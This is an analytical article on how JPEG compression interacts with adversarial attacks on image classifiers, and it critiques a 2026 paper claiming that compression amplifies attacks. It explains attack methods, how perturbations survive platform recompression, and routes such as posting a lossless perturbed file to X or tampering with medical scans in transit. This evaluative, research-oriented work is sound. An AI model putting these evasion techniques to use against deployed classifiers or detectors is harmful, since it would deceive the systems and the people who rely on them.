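# Does lossy image compression make classifiers easier to attack?

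## How JPEG discards information and how adversarial attacks work

An image classifier is a program, now nearly always a neural network, that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of categories. Small deliberate changes to the picture, called adversarial perturbations, can make the classifier choose the wrong category even when a person sees no difference. Most pictures that reach a classifier have gone through lossy compression, which shrinks an image file by permanently discarding some of its information. JPEG is the most familiar method, and phones, messaging apps and websites use it routinely.

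For years, researchers studying JPEG and adversarial attacks together mostly treated compression as a way to remove perturbations from an image. Evans, Jandu and colleagues (2026) argued in *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction* that compression can also help the attacker. They claim it moves an image closer to the boundary between the classifier's categories, so a perturbation of a given size is more effective when the attacker adds it after compression. Evaluating this claim requires knowing what JPEG discards and how researchers build and measure attacks.

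### One block through JPEG

The JPEG standard is ITU's *Information technology* (1992), from the United Nations agency for telecommunications, and ITU still lists it as in force. The usual treatment of colour comes from a companion document by Hamilton (1992), in *JPEG File Interchange Format*. Each pixel starts as a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255. The encoder turns these into one brightness value, Y (luminance), and two colour differences, Cb and Cr (chrominance):

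Y = 0.587 G + 0.299 R + 0.114 B

Cb = 128 + (B − Y) / 1.772

Cr = 128 + (R − Y) / 1.402

This step loses almost nothing beyond what rounding to whole numbers removes. The next step discards more. Human eyes resolve colour less finely than brightness, so encoders usually store the colour planes at lower resolution (chroma subsampling). By default, the widely used JPEG library libjpeg-turbo stores one Cb and one Cr sample for every 2×2 square of pixels (set in *jcparam.c*). With the simple averaging filter that Hamilton describes, each of those samples is the mean of four neighbours. Subsampling reduces the data from three numbers per pixel to an average of one and a half. The averaging removes a perturbation that flips colour from each pixel to the next without changing brightness, before JPEG rounds any coefficients.

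The encoder then cuts each plane into blocks of 8×8 samples, subtracts 128 from every sample, and applies the discrete cosine transform (DCT). The transform rewrites the 64 samples as weights on 64 fixed cosine patterns:

S(u,v) = ¼ C(u) C(v) Σₓ Σᵧ s(x,y) cos[(2x+1)uπ/16] cos[(2y+1)vπ/16]

Here s(x,y) is the sample in column x and row y, u and v index horizontal and vertical frequency, and all four indices run from 0 to 7. C(0) is 1/√2 and every other C is 1. Each S(u,v) is a DCT coefficient, the strength of one spatial frequency in the block. S(0,0) is eight times the block's mean, and the other coefficients describe finer variation as u and v increase. Apart from limits of numerical precision, the inverse transform returns the same 64 samples.

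The main loss comes from quantization, which uses a table with a step size Q(u,v) for each of the 64 frequencies. The encoder stores each coefficient S as round(S/Q), and the decoder multiplies that by Q, which recovers only the multiple of Q nearest to S. The standard offers example tables, and libjpeg-turbo builds on them. Their luminance steps range from 10 at one of the lowest frequencies to 121 at a high one. In the chrominance table, 51 of the 64 steps are 99.

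Users rarely touch the table. They choose a quality factor from 1 to 100, a convention of the software with no definition in the standard. For a quality factor F, libjpeg-turbo computes a percentage s:

s = 5000 / F if F is below 50

s = 200 − 2F if F is 50 or more

It multiplies every entry of the example table by s/100, rounds to a whole number, and keeps the result between 1 and 255.

| Quality factor | Scale s | Luminance step for the block's mean | Luminance step for the highest frequency |
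|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 95 | 10% | 2 | 10 |
| 75 (library default) | 50% | 8 | 50 |
| 50 | 100% | 16 | 99 |
| 25 | 200% | 32 | 198 |
| 10 | 500% | 80 | 255 |

The quality scale is far from linear. Lowering quality from 95 to 75 multiplies s by five, and so does lowering it from 50 to 10, although in the second case many of the steps grow less because they are capped at 255. Even quality 100 loses a little information, because a step of 1 still rounds coefficients to whole numbers.

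*Standards-Based Codecs* lists the coefficients of an actual block. The top left coefficient is 214, with 49 beside it and 34 below it, and nearly all the others have a magnitude of 15 or less. Dividing by the steps in the luminance table at quality 50 and rounding turns these three into 13, 4 and 3, which decode as 208, 44 and 36. Of the 64 coefficients, 53 become zero and 10 do not. The remaining coefficient is 8 and its step is 16, so the quotient is 0.5, exactly halfway between 0 and 1.

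The remaining encoding steps are lossless. The encoder lists the rounded coefficients from low to high frequency, so that the zeros form long runs, and compresses the list. The decoder unpacks the coefficients, multiplies them by the entries in the quantization table, inverts the transform, adds 128, clips the values to between 0 and 255, enlarges the colour planes and converts the image back to red, green and blue.

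### What rounding does to a small change

A coefficient with a quantization step of 16 can only decode to a multiple of 16, and the switch from 0 to 16 comes at 8. A value of 7.9 therefore decodes as 0 and 8.1 decodes as 16, so rounding turns a difference of 0.2 into a difference of 16. The same difference between 3.9 and 4.1 disappears, because both values decode as 0.

A change of 0.2 is realistic, because altering the block's corner pixel by one grey level moves this coefficient by 0.21. If the coefficient then rounds to 16 instead of 0, the decoded block changes by up to 3.4 grey levels per pixel, in a ripple across all 64 pixels.

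If coefficients are spread evenly across a rounding step of width Q, a change of size d crosses a rounding boundary with probability d/Q. For a change of 0.2 and a step of 16, that is one time in 80. Rounding then enlarges the change to a full step, 80 times its original size, and the other 79 times it erases the change completely. Under this assumption, the two effects cancel on average. Real coefficients are not spread evenly, though. At high frequencies most of them lie close to zero, far from the boundary at half a step, so erasure far outweighs enlargement.

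*Feature Distillation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2018) shows that JPEG's rounding can either remove an adversarial perturbation or enlarge it. A quantization step wide enough to round the perturbation to zero on its own can still fail to remove it if the image's own coefficient is near a rounding boundary. The perturbation can then push the coefficient across that boundary, producing an error larger than the perturbation itself. *MetaCloak-JPEG* (Fardin, Alam and colleagues, 2026), whose proof of concept used only four face images, measured how much energy survives compression at each frequency. At quality 50, at least 95% survived at low frequencies and 56.5% at high frequencies.

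Rounding is also flat almost everywhere, with sudden jumps between the flat stretches. The usual attacks follow the slope, or gradient, which is zero on a flat stretch. Fardin and colleagues found that the gradient through standard JPEG was exactly zero. Whether this hinders an attacker depends on whether the attack has to pass through the compressor.

Evans and colleagues also tested two compressors that do not use cosines. Principal component analysis (PCA) keeps only the directions along which image data vary most. PatchSVD cuts the image into patches and uses singular value decomposition to write each patch as a sum of simple layers. It keeps only the largest layers, with more for patches that hold more detail.

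### Attacks, budgets and margins

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered, usually imperceptibly, to make a classifier mislabel it. In a typical case from *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images* (Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy, 2016), a network labelled a photograph of a lizard "agama" with probability 0.99. After a change of one part in 255 per pixel value, the network labelled it "rock crab" with probability 0.93.

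The attacker adds a perturbation δ to the image x, and a budget ε limits the perturbation's size, as measured by a norm: ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, so an L∞ budget lets the attacker alter every pixel, each by at most ε. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of squared changes, so an L2 budget allows a large change to a few pixels or a small change to many. *Defensive Quantization* (Lin, Gan and Han, 2019) describes an L∞ budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale as common. Papers that scale pixels from 0 to 1 write the same budget as 8/255, or about 0.03.

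If every value in a colour image changes by 8/255, the L∞ norm of the change is 8/255 at any image size, but the L2 norm grows from about 1.7 for a 32×32 image to about 12 for a 224×224 one.

Attackers also differ in what they know. An attacker with white-box access has the network's architecture and weights and can compute gradients, which measure how the output responds to each pixel. With black-box access, the attacker sees at most the network's answers. Black-box attacks can still work because adversarial examples often carry over between networks. Dziugaite and colleagues describe how an attacker can train an auxiliary network on related data, create adversarial examples for it, and use them against the hidden target.

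How close is an image to being misclassified? A classifier f gives each class k a score f_k(x) and picks the highest. For an image of true class y, the margin is the true class's score minus the best score of any other class:

m(x) = f_y(x) − max_{k≠y} f_k(x)

A positive margin means a correct answer. The robust radius is the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the answer, and this is the quantity that matters for security. Finding it exactly is hard for a large network, so Evans and colleagues use a common approximation:

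r(x) ≈ m(x) / ‖∇f(x)‖

The numerator, the margin, is how far the score has to fall, and the denominator, the size of the gradient, is how fast it can fall per unit of perturbation. Strictly, the gradient should be that of the margin, and for an L∞ budget its size is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. A margin of 3 with a gradient of size 30 gives a radius of 0.1. Multiplying all the network's scores by ten raises the margin to 30 and the gradient's size to 300, so the radius stays at 0.1. A smaller margin therefore means a smaller radius unless the gradient shrinks at least in proportion.

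### FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is the simplest attack that uses gradients. Training a network means lowering a loss L(x,y), a number that is high when the network does badly on image x with label y. FGSM computes the gradient of that loss with respect to the pixels and moves every pixel value by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y))

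FGSM is fast because it needs only one gradient computation. It changes each pixel very slightly, but the thousands of changes all increase the classifier's loss, so their effects add up.

The DCT preserves the sum of squares, so if every pixel in an 8×8 block of a grey image changes by ε, the block's 64 coefficients change by a root-mean-square of ε. No coefficient can change by more than 8ε, the bound that Liu and colleagues use. At ε = 8, a typical coefficient changes by about 8, while the quantization steps in the luminance table at quality 50 range from 10 to 121. Low-frequency parts of the perturbation therefore have a fair chance of surviving quantization, but most of the high-frequency part is lost.

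FGSM trusts a single slope measured at the starting point. If the loss curves sharply nearby, Lin and colleagues note, that slope can point the wrong way. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and measures the slope afresh each time:

xₙ₊₁ = clip(xₙ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(xₙ, y)))

Here α is the step size, and "clip" moves any pixel more than ε from its original value back to that limit. The attack starts from a random point within ε of the original image. For an ε of 8 grey levels, Lin and colleagues used ten iterations with steps of one level. PGD is much stronger than FGSM at the same ε, but the result depends on the step size and the number of steps, and a poor choice makes a network look safer than it is.

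Robust accuracy is the share of images that a network still classifies correctly under a given attack. A better attack might lower it further, so the result from any one attack is only an upper bound. Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published AutoAttack in 2020 to address badly tuned evaluations. It runs two versions of PGD that adjust their step sizes automatically, a third gradient attack that searches for the smallest successful perturbation, and a black-box attack that needs no gradients and so works even where they are useless. An image counts as robust only if the network classifies it correctly under all four. Evans and colleagues put AutoAttack's running time at 5 to 10 times that of PGD.

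Researchers often report visible distortion alongside accuracy, as peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels. For pixel values between 0 and 1,

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(1 / MSE)

where MSE is the mean squared difference between the two images. Higher means more alike. Identical images have an infinite PSNR, for which Evans and colleagues enter 100. An FGSM perturbation of 8/255 that moves every value gives about 30 dB, and halving it adds 6 dB. PSNR is blind to aim, however. In the ImageNet experiments of Evans and colleagues, JPEG at quality 25 with no attack at all came out at about 29 dB, close to that FGSM figure, and compression alone did only moderate harm to accuracy.

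### The test images, and where they came from

Studies in this area often use three sets of labelled photographs. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of 32×32 pixels in ten classes, and CIFAR-100 has the same number of images, at the same size, in 100 classes. The usual version of ImageNet has 1,000 classes, with more than a million training photographs and 50,000 validation photographs. Researchers typically crop these to about 224×224 pixels.

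JPEG's effect depends on image size. A CIFAR image has 16 luminance blocks and, after subsampling, only four blocks in each colour plane, so a single block can cover an animal's whole head. A 224×224 ImageNet crop has 784 luminance blocks. The same quality factor therefore removes detail at a very different scale relative to the object, and a result on CIFAR may not carry over to ImageNet.

ImageNet's photographs were JPEG files to begin with, and Dziugaite and colleagues point out that the same is true of virtually every image classification data set. An ordinary "uncompressed" experiment on ImageNet therefore starts from decoded JPEGs, and the network was trained on them too.

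A second round of JPEG still changes such images because researchers resize and crop them first. Dziugaite and colleagues, for example, scaled the shorter side to 256 pixels and cut out the central 221×221. After that, the old blocks no longer line up with the new ones, and the encoder rounds a fresh set of coefficients. If the encoder used the same table on the same grid of blocks without this resizing and cropping, it would change almost nothing, because every coefficient would already be a multiple of its step. On ImageNet, then, a comparison of "compressed" with "uncompressed" images compares two rounds of compression with one.

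## Where the attacker acts: before, after or inside compression

Compression has two halves, often on different machines. An encoder E turns the pixels x into a file of rounded coefficients, and a decoder D later turns that file back into pixels. The classifier works on the decoded picture, C(x) = D(E(x)). An attacker can change the pixels before the encoder runs, the numbers in the file, or the pixels that come out of the decoder:

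Attack before compression: the classifier sees C(x + δ), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Attack after compression: the classifier sees C(x) + η, with ‖η‖ ≤ ε

Coefficient attack: the classifier sees D(E(x) + κ), where κ is a list of whole numbers with a limit of its own

Without an attack, a coefficient of 5 with a quantization step of 16 decodes as 0. An attacker who adds 2 before compression raises the coefficient to 7, which still decodes as 0. An attacker who adds 2 after decoding changes the value the classifier receives from 0 to 2. An attacker who edits the compressed file cannot add 2, because the smallest possible edit changes the stored 0 to 1, which decodes as 16.

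Edits to the file are therefore coarse. At quality 50, raising the stored number for a block's mean by one brightens the whole block by 2 grey levels. The same edit at the highest frequency adds a ripple of up to 24 grey levels, so an attack that edits these numbers needs its own methods for choosing which ones to change.

### What each attacker has to control

Attacking before compression takes the least access, because anyone who supplies the picture can do it, including a user who uploads a photograph or a person who interferes with what a camera captures. The attackers in *GhostImage* (2020) make a camera-based classifier detect nonexistent objects or mislabel real ones without touching the camera's hardware, firmware or images. Any compression the camera applies happens after the attack.

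Attacking after compression requires write access to the decoded pixels, which normally exist only in the memory of the machine running the classifier. *Attacking Deep Learning AI Hardware with Universal Adversarial Perturbation* (Sadi, Talukder and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates such an attack in simulation. Malware or a hardware trojan adds noise inside the accelerator, the chip that runs the network, and so bypasses any detector that inspects images at the source. The noise is a universal perturbation, one fixed pattern that misleads the network on many different images, so the malware doesn't have to compute a new one each time. An intruder with this much access might find it simpler to overwrite the classifier's output, so attacking after compression matters mainly when the intruder can reach the input but not the output.

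An attacker can also alter images in storage or in transit. *CT-GAN* (2019) identifies the points in a hospital network where an attacker could tamper with medical scans, including the server that archives them and the wiring between scanner and server, where an inserted device could change unencrypted data as it passes. If the attacker decodes a JPEG and perturbs the pixels, saving the result as a new JPEG compresses it again. The classifier then receives C(C(x) + η), and the rounding can erase the perturbation η. The attacker can avoid this by editing the JPEG's coefficients directly. Replacing the JPEG with a lossless file, such as a PNG, would deliver exactly C(x) + η, provided that the receiving system accepts the format and nobody notices the much larger file.

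An attacker who compromises a camera or edge device is in a similar position. *RobustEdge* (2023) describes a low-power device that captures data and sends it to a classifier in the cloud. If the device sends JPEGs, an intruder on it controls the original pixels, the encoder (including the quality factor) and the file, but can't reach the decoded pixels, which are in the cloud. The intruder can therefore carry out an attack before compression or a coefficient attack, but an attack after compression again needs a lossless file. Getting into such a device can be easy. *Security of Medical Cyber-physical Systems* (2019) lists three routes into hospital imaging machines: the vendor's update servers, public WiFi that the hospital has not isolated from its internal network, and taking the machine apart to reach its disk.

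### What Evans and colleagues actually perturb

In their experiments, Evans and colleagues perturb the decoded image, although they describe their attacks as working "directly in compressed representations", which sounds like a coefficient attack. They run a photograph x through libjpeg and feed the decoded image C(x) to a standard network that takes pixels. They then compute the gradient of the loss with respect to C(x) and add the perturbation η to it. JPEG plays no part after decoding, so the attack is ordinary FGSM or PGD on a lower-quality picture.

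The attacker therefore needs no gradient through the compressor, as Evans and colleagues point out, so JPEG's rounding does not hinder this attack.

The victim's system therefore also doesn't need to contain a compressor, because anyone who can submit pixels to a classifier can save the photograph at low quality first and perturb it afterwards. Compression is then a step in the attack, with the drawback for the attacker that it visibly damages the picture. Attacks on ImageNet already have the form C(x) + η, because the photographs were JPEGs to begin with. The experiments compare pixel attacks on higher- and lower-quality copies of the same images. Accuracy under attack was generally lower on the lower-quality copies, while compressing after the attack restored some of the lost accuracy.

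### What platforms do to an upload

Evans and colleagues give social media as their leading example of compression before classification. It fits their threat model poorly, because an attacker who uploads an image normally perturbs it before the platform compresses it. The classifier then receives C(x + δ), and compression tends to weaken the attack when applied in that order.

Several groups have measured this compression by uploading images, downloading them again and reading the quantization table from the file. In *Generating Robust Adversarial Examples against Online Social Networks (OSNs)* (2023), Liu, Zhou and colleagues did this with adversarial images made from 3,000 ImageNet photographs. Facebook used quality factor 92 for most of them. For two Chinese services, the researchers settled on 58 for WeChat and 85 for QQ. In *TrueFake* (2025), Dell'Anna, Montibeller and Boato sent 60,000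 real and AI-generated images through each of Facebook, X and Telegram. Facebook's quality factor varied between 61 and 92 depending on the image, while X and Telegram each used a constant value. *Stego Battlefield* (2026), a study of hidden messages in images, reports that Facebook uses a quality factor of about 90 and stores colour at half resolution in each direction.

The scale s, the percentage by which libjpeg-turbo multiplies its example table, makes these settings easier to compare:

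| Where | Quality factor | Scale s |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook, most images in Liu and colleagues | 92 | 16% |
| Facebook, lowest in Dell'Anna and colleagues | 61 | 78% |
| X | 87 | 26% |
| Telegram | 85 | 30% |
| QQ | 85 | 30% |
| WeChat | 58 | 84% |
| JPEG attacks of Evans and colleagues, default | 55 | 90% |

The default quality of 55 is close to WeChat's setting, but its rounding steps are more than five times as wide as those Facebook mostly uses. Results at that quality may therefore not apply to a typical Facebook image, even if an attacker could somehow act after the platform's compression.

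Platforms do more to images than apply JPEG compression. According to earlier work that Liu and colleagues summarize, Facebook also clips pixel values, shrinks images above 2,048 pixels and applies an enhancement filter whose details outsiders do not know. Dell'Anna and colleagues, who uploaded images through the platforms' programming interfaces, found that Facebook shrank anything wider than 720 pixels, a much lower limit. X shrank images wider than 1,200 pixels, and Telegram shrank those taller than 800.

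They also found that X did not resize or compress images of up to 768×768 pixels. An uploader could therefore attack after compression, without breaking into any system, by perturbing a heavily compressed photograph and posting it to X as a lossless file within that size limit. A classifier at X would then receive C(x) + η intact, unless it processed the image first.

### How many attacks survive the upload

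Liu and colleagues also measured how real transmission affects adversarial images. They attacked networks with white-box access and counted how many images fooled the network before and after passing through the platform. For ImageNet images sent over Facebook, the L∞ budget was one grey level out of 255. The table gives the share of 200 images that fooled a ResNet-50, a widely used classifier. MI-FGSM is an iterated FGSM with momentum. C&W, the Carlini and Wagner attack, has no fixed budget and looks for a very small perturbation that succeeds.

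| Attack | Before upload | After Facebook | Trained on simulator, before upload | Trained on simulator, after Facebook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 87.5% | 66.5% | 86.5% | 76.0% |
| PGD | 94.0% | 43.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% |
| MI-FGSM | 98.5% | 67.0% | 93.0% | 88.0% |
| C&W | 100% | 19.0% | 100% | 70.5% |

Facebook's processing cut PGD's success by more than half and C&W's by four fifths. Liu and colleagues suggest that C&W is fragile because it stops just past the decision boundary, where a small disturbance can push the image back across it. FGSM was weaker than PGD before upload but survived the processing better.

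It is surprising that so much survived, because in a related test on ResNet-50, Facebook's processing changed the attacked images by nearly 5 grey levels (root mean square), several times the attacker's budget. Most of that change had little to do with the direction of the attacker's perturbation. The study gives no figure for unattacked images, so some of the errors after transmission may come from the processing alone, but C&W's 19% suggests that this share is small.

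The two right-hand columns show what an attacker recovers by planning for the platform. Liu and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate Facebook from 3,000 pairs of images, each before upload and after download. It ends in a layer that imitates JPEG at quality 92, with a smooth curve in place of rounding so that gradients can pass. The attack then raises a weighted sum of two losses:

λ · L(f(x*), y) + (1 − λ) · L(f(G(x*)), y)

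Here x* is the attacked image, G is the simulator, and λ sets how much weight the unprocessed version gets. With the simulator, PGD's success rate after upload to Facebook rose from 43.5% to 88.5%. Most of the gain came from the JPEG layer, since the best version of the simulator without it reached only 60.5%. An older method that imitates only JPEG reached 81.5% after upload, but its images fooled the network only 58% of the time before upload.

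The attacker has to know which platform the image will pass through. Against another network, VGG-19, plain PGD succeeded on 45% of images after Facebook, 19.5% after WeChat and 21% after QQ. Training on the Facebook simulator raised the success rate to 93% after Facebook, but only to 25% after WeChat and 26% after QQ. QQ weakened the attacks about as much as WeChat despite its much gentler JPEG setting, so the quality factor alone does not predict which attacks survive. The main experiments used only 100 test images for WeChat and 50 for QQ because the platforms limit uploads.

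A larger perturbation budget makes the platform matter less. *Three-in-One* (Lv, Tang and colleagues, 2024) tests perturbations that people can add to their own photographs to stop face search engines from finding other pictures of them. The user is technically the attacker, with a budget of 16 grey levels. For unaltered photographs uploaded to Facebook, search precision averaged 84% across four networks. An existing perturbation not designed for any platform cut this to 33%, and one trained against simulated processing cut it to 23%. On the Chinese platform Weibo, the two perturbations gave almost the same precision, 19% and 18% respectively. Each figure is based on 84 images per method and platform.

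### Which frequencies get through

A perturbation's frequency also affects how much of it survives. At quality 50, Fardin and colleagues found the heaviest losses at the highest frequencies, where the two frequency indices add up to 10 or more. Coefficients there kept only 15–20% of their magnitude, far less than the average for high frequencies. They give two inconsistent figures for the lowest frequencies, 80–90% and at least 95%. An attacker who wants a perturbation to survive should therefore put it in the low and middle frequencies.

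These figures describe the coefficients of the images. For the perturbation itself, Fardin and colleagues define a survival score that combines how well its direction and its size hold up:

survival = √( cos(δ_before, δ_after) · min(1, ‖δ_after‖ / ‖δ_before‖) )

δ_after is the difference between the compressed versions of the perturbed and the clean image. Training through simulated JPEG, at qualities that fell gradually from 95 towards 50, raised the score from about 35% to 91.3%. The square root flatters both numbers, since the products underneath are about 0.12 and 0.83. The test involved no real platform, and its target was an image generator. Nor is the approach as new as Fardin and colleagues believe, since the Facebook experiments of 2023 already sent gradients through a simulated JPEG layer. The survey *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (2026) describes several other protective methods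 that move the perturbation into frequency bands that survive re-encoding.

Detectors of AI-generated images face the same kind of uploader. In *The Deployment Gap in AI Media Detection*, Budhkar, Dhara and Sheth (2026) optimized perturbations through simulated resizing, JPEG and screenshots, and confined them to a strip covering 22% of the image's height. With changes limited to 16 grey levels, the share of fake images that passed as real rose from 5.5% to 78%. A second analysis of the same detector and strip, which included confidence intervals, gave a much smaller rise, from 1% to 36%. Budhkar and colleagues did not test real platforms or attacks optimized without the simulated processing, so their results show that such attacks can work, but not how much the simulation helped.

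Compression can also degrade a detector even without an attack. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that JPEG at quality 90 slightly improved detection of attacked images because it disturbed the perturbations. Stronger compression degraded the detectors more than it weakened the attack.

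## The 2026 experiments that report amplification

Evans and colleagues published their experiments on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the ImageNet validation photographs in April 2026. On ImageNet, JPEG compression appeared to make PGD attacks much more effective. A ResNet-50 classified 80.10% of the photographs correctly without an attack, 9.67% under PGD, and 0.98% when JPEG compression came before PGD. On CIFAR-100, however, a ResNet-50 was more accurate under JPEG followed by PGD than under PGD alone. Some of the published figures also contradict one another, so the size of the effect is hard to determine.

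### Networks, compressors and attacks

The experiments cover two types of network. ResNets slide small filters across the image, and the number in the name (18, 34 or 50) is the number of layers. Vision transformers (ViTs) cut the image into square patches and relate every patch to every other. ViT-B/16 is a base-sized transformer and ViT-L/16 is a larger one, both with patches 16 pixels wide.

Evans and colleagues compressed each image with JPEG at quality 55, PCA keeping 50 components, or PatchSVD, and then ran FGSM or PGD on the result. For comparison, they ran FGSM, PGD, AutoAttack and two more specialised attacks on uncompressed images. Block shuffle and rotation (BSR) rearranges parts of the image while computing gradients, so that the perturbation carries over to other networks. Attention-Fool targets the mechanism transformers use to relate patches to each other. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-18's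 accuracy was 87.70% under BSR, 28.85% under Attention-Fool and 0.00% under PGD, so PGD is the more demanding comparison for that network. The main tables contain no results for AutoAttack after compression.

Each result is one accuracy and one PSNR, with no range showing how much either would vary between runs. The runs with compression alone used harsher settings than the attacks did, with JPEG at quality 25 instead of 55 and PCA with 22 components instead of 50.

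Evans and colleagues write that every network used the stock ImageNet weights from Torchvision, PyTorch's image library, with no further training, but this fits only part of their data. The description is believable for ImageNet. PyTorch's *Models and pre-trained weights* lists accuracies of 69.76% for ResNet-18, 80.86% for the newer ResNet-50 weights, 81.07% for ViT-B/16 and 79.66% for ViT-L/16. Evans and colleagues measured accuracies 0.8 to 2.5 points lower, which a difference in resizing or cropping could explain.

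The same description cannot be right for CIFAR. The stock classifiers choose among ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so without further training they could not label 79.26% of CIFAR-100 correctly, as the ResNet-18 did. The experiments probably used public models trained on CIFAR by Eduardo Dadalto, because the accuracies of all four networks match to two decimals. Dadalto's ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 reach 94.98% and 94.65% on CIFAR-10, and Dadalto's ResNet-18 reaches 79.26% on CIFAR-100. For the fourth network, Dadalto records a best accuracy of 80.93% in *resnet50_cifar100*, under the account name edadaltocg. The mistake in the description does not invalidate the CIFAR results, but they cannot be reproduced by following it.

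### How much JPEG adds to an attack on ImageNet

The table gives accuracies for cases that support amplification and cases that do not. A dash marks a combination missing from the main tables.

| Data set, network and attack | No attack | JPEG alone | Attack alone | JPEG, then attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, PGD | 80.10% | 66.29% | 9.67% | 0.98% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, FGSM | 80.10% | 66.29% | 52.46% | 32.64% |
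| ImageNet, ViT-L/16, PGD | 78.83% | 68.67% | 6.30% | 0.59% |
| CIFAR-100, ViT-L/16, PGD | 85.87% | – | 14.47% | 3.67% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18, FGSM | 79.26% | – | 10.03% | 8.46% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50, FGSM | 94.65% | – | 15.78% | 15.58% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18, PGD | 79.26% | – | 0.01% | 4.73% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50, PGD | 80.93% | – | 0.12% | 8.91% |

Part of any drop in the last column comes from compression itself, which makes a network misclassify some images before any attack. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, JPEG alone lowered accuracy by 13.81 points, from 80.10% to 66.29%. Without JPEG, PGD lowered accuracy from 80.10% to 9.67%, leaving 12.1% of the originally correct images correct. If PGD had left the same share correct after JPEG, accuracy would have been 8.0%. The reported figure is 0.98%, so by this estimate compression alone accounts for less than two points of the nearly nine-point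 drop from 9.67%.

This estimate probably overstates how much compression alone contributes. The attacks used JPEG at quality 55, which should do less damage than quality 25. The photographs that JPEG pushes into the wrong class are also likely to be ones the network barely classified correctly, and PGD would have caused most of those to be misclassified anyway.

The same calculation gives a smaller but still clear effect for FGSM. Of the photographs ResNet-50 classified correctly before the attack, it still classified 65% correctly after FGSM without compression and 49% with compression. For ViT-L/16, the shares were 61% and 49%. The drop was largest for ResNet-18, from 23% to under 3%.

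PCA produced similar results, so the effect does not depend on JPEG's cosine patterns. With PCA before PGD, accuracy was 1.00% for ResNet-50 and 0.60% for ViT-L/16, almost the same as with JPEG. With FGSM, however, ViT-L/16's accuracy fell to 23.40% after PCA and 33.63% after JPEG, while ResNet-50's was about 33% with either.

PGD did far more damage in the runs with compression. These figures show that compression was the reason only if the attacks were otherwise equally strong, but the listed defaults gave PGD a larger budget after JPEG and ten steps instead of five.

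Plain PGD was also a weak baseline for ResNet-50. Without any compression, AutoAttack cut this network's accuracy to 3.82%, compared with 9.67% for PGD. Its images had a higher PSNR (49.02 dB against 38.25 dB), so larger changes to the images are unlikely to explain the lower accuracy. A stronger attack on the uncompressed photographs would therefore have narrowed the gap, though JPEG followed by PGD still gave the lowest accuracy.

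### CIFAR gives a mixed picture

On CIFAR-100, JPEG made PGD less effective against both ResNets in the main table. PGD alone reduced ResNet-18's accuracy to 0.01%, but accuracy was 4.73% when the images were compressed before the attack. For ResNet-50, the figures were 0.12% and 8.91%. Evans and colleagues nevertheless conclude that attacks after compression do more damage "across datasets, architectures, and attack types".

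PGD alone already defeats nearly every image on these networks, so they were a poor place to look for amplification because a stronger attack could not do visibly better. Both ResNets stayed below 0.1% accuracy under PGD, with or without PCA or PatchSVD applied first. But the lack of room for improvement cannot explain why hundreds of images survived PGD when JPEG was applied first.

JPEG did help the attacker against ViT-L/16, which had more accuracy left to lose. Its accuracy under PGD fell from 14.47% without JPEG to 3.67% with it on CIFAR-100, and from 12.05% to 4.89% on CIFAR-10. The uncompressed baseline is again open to doubt. The listed default for plain PGD is five steps of one grey level, while the stated budget for this network was 0.06, or about 15 levels. If the default steps applied, the attack could move each pixel value by only a third of that budget from its random starting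 point. AutoAttack, also without compression, lowered accuracy further than PGD did, to 6.79% on CIFAR-100 and 8.74% on CIFAR-10.

The FGSM results on CIFAR all point towards amplification, but the accuracy gap varies widely. It was 0.20 points for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, and on CIFAR-100 it was 1.57 points for ResNet-18 and 13.38 points for ViT-L/16. Compression alone could account for the smaller gaps. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, JPEG would have to lower the accuracy without an attack from 79.26% to about 67%. If FGSM then cut accuracy by the same proportion as it does without JPEG, the result would be the reported 8.46%. Evans and colleagues describe the loss from JPEG alone on CIFAR-100 as moderate.

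### Figures that disagree

Evans and colleagues illustrate amplification with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. They write that FGSM with a budget of 0.03 reduces accuracy to 23.4%, or to 8.5% when JPEG is applied first, a gap of about 15 points. Their main table gives 10.03% for FGSM on the same network with the same stated budget, which leaves a gap of 1.57 points.

A separate experiment, in which they varied the budget, adds to the confusion. These are its results for the same network:

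| Budget ε | FGSM | JPEG, then FGSM | Gap in points | PGD | JPEG, then PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 42.10% | 38.20% | 3.90 | 28.50% | 22.10% |
| 0.04 | 22.80% | 19.50% | 3.30 | 0.04% | 0.01% |
| 0.06 | 10.03% | 8.46% | 1.57 | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| 0.08 | 4.50% | 3.80% | 0.70 | 0.00% | 0.00% |

This experiment reports the 10.03% figure at a budget of 0.06, whereas the main table reports it at 0.03. The figures for JPEG, PCA and PatchSVD followed by FGSM also appear in both, so the two evidently report the same four results under different budgets. The amount of distortion suggests that 0.03 is correct. The main table gives a PSNR of 30.22 dB for FGSM, and shifting every pixel value by 0.03 produces about 30.5 dB, compared with about 24.4 dB for a shift of 0.06.

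The accuracies fit the larger budget better. An FGSM accuracy of 23.4% would sit just below a budget of 0.04 in the table above, and 10.03% would fit naturally at 0.06. If that is right, the 15-point gap compares FGSM at roughly 0.04 with JPEG followed by FGSM at 0.06, and much of it comes from the larger perturbation. If the smaller budget is right, the same attack has two different accuracies at the same budget, and the whole FGSM half of the table above is suspect. In every table where Evans and colleagues compare FGSM with its JPEG version on this network, the gap is below four points.

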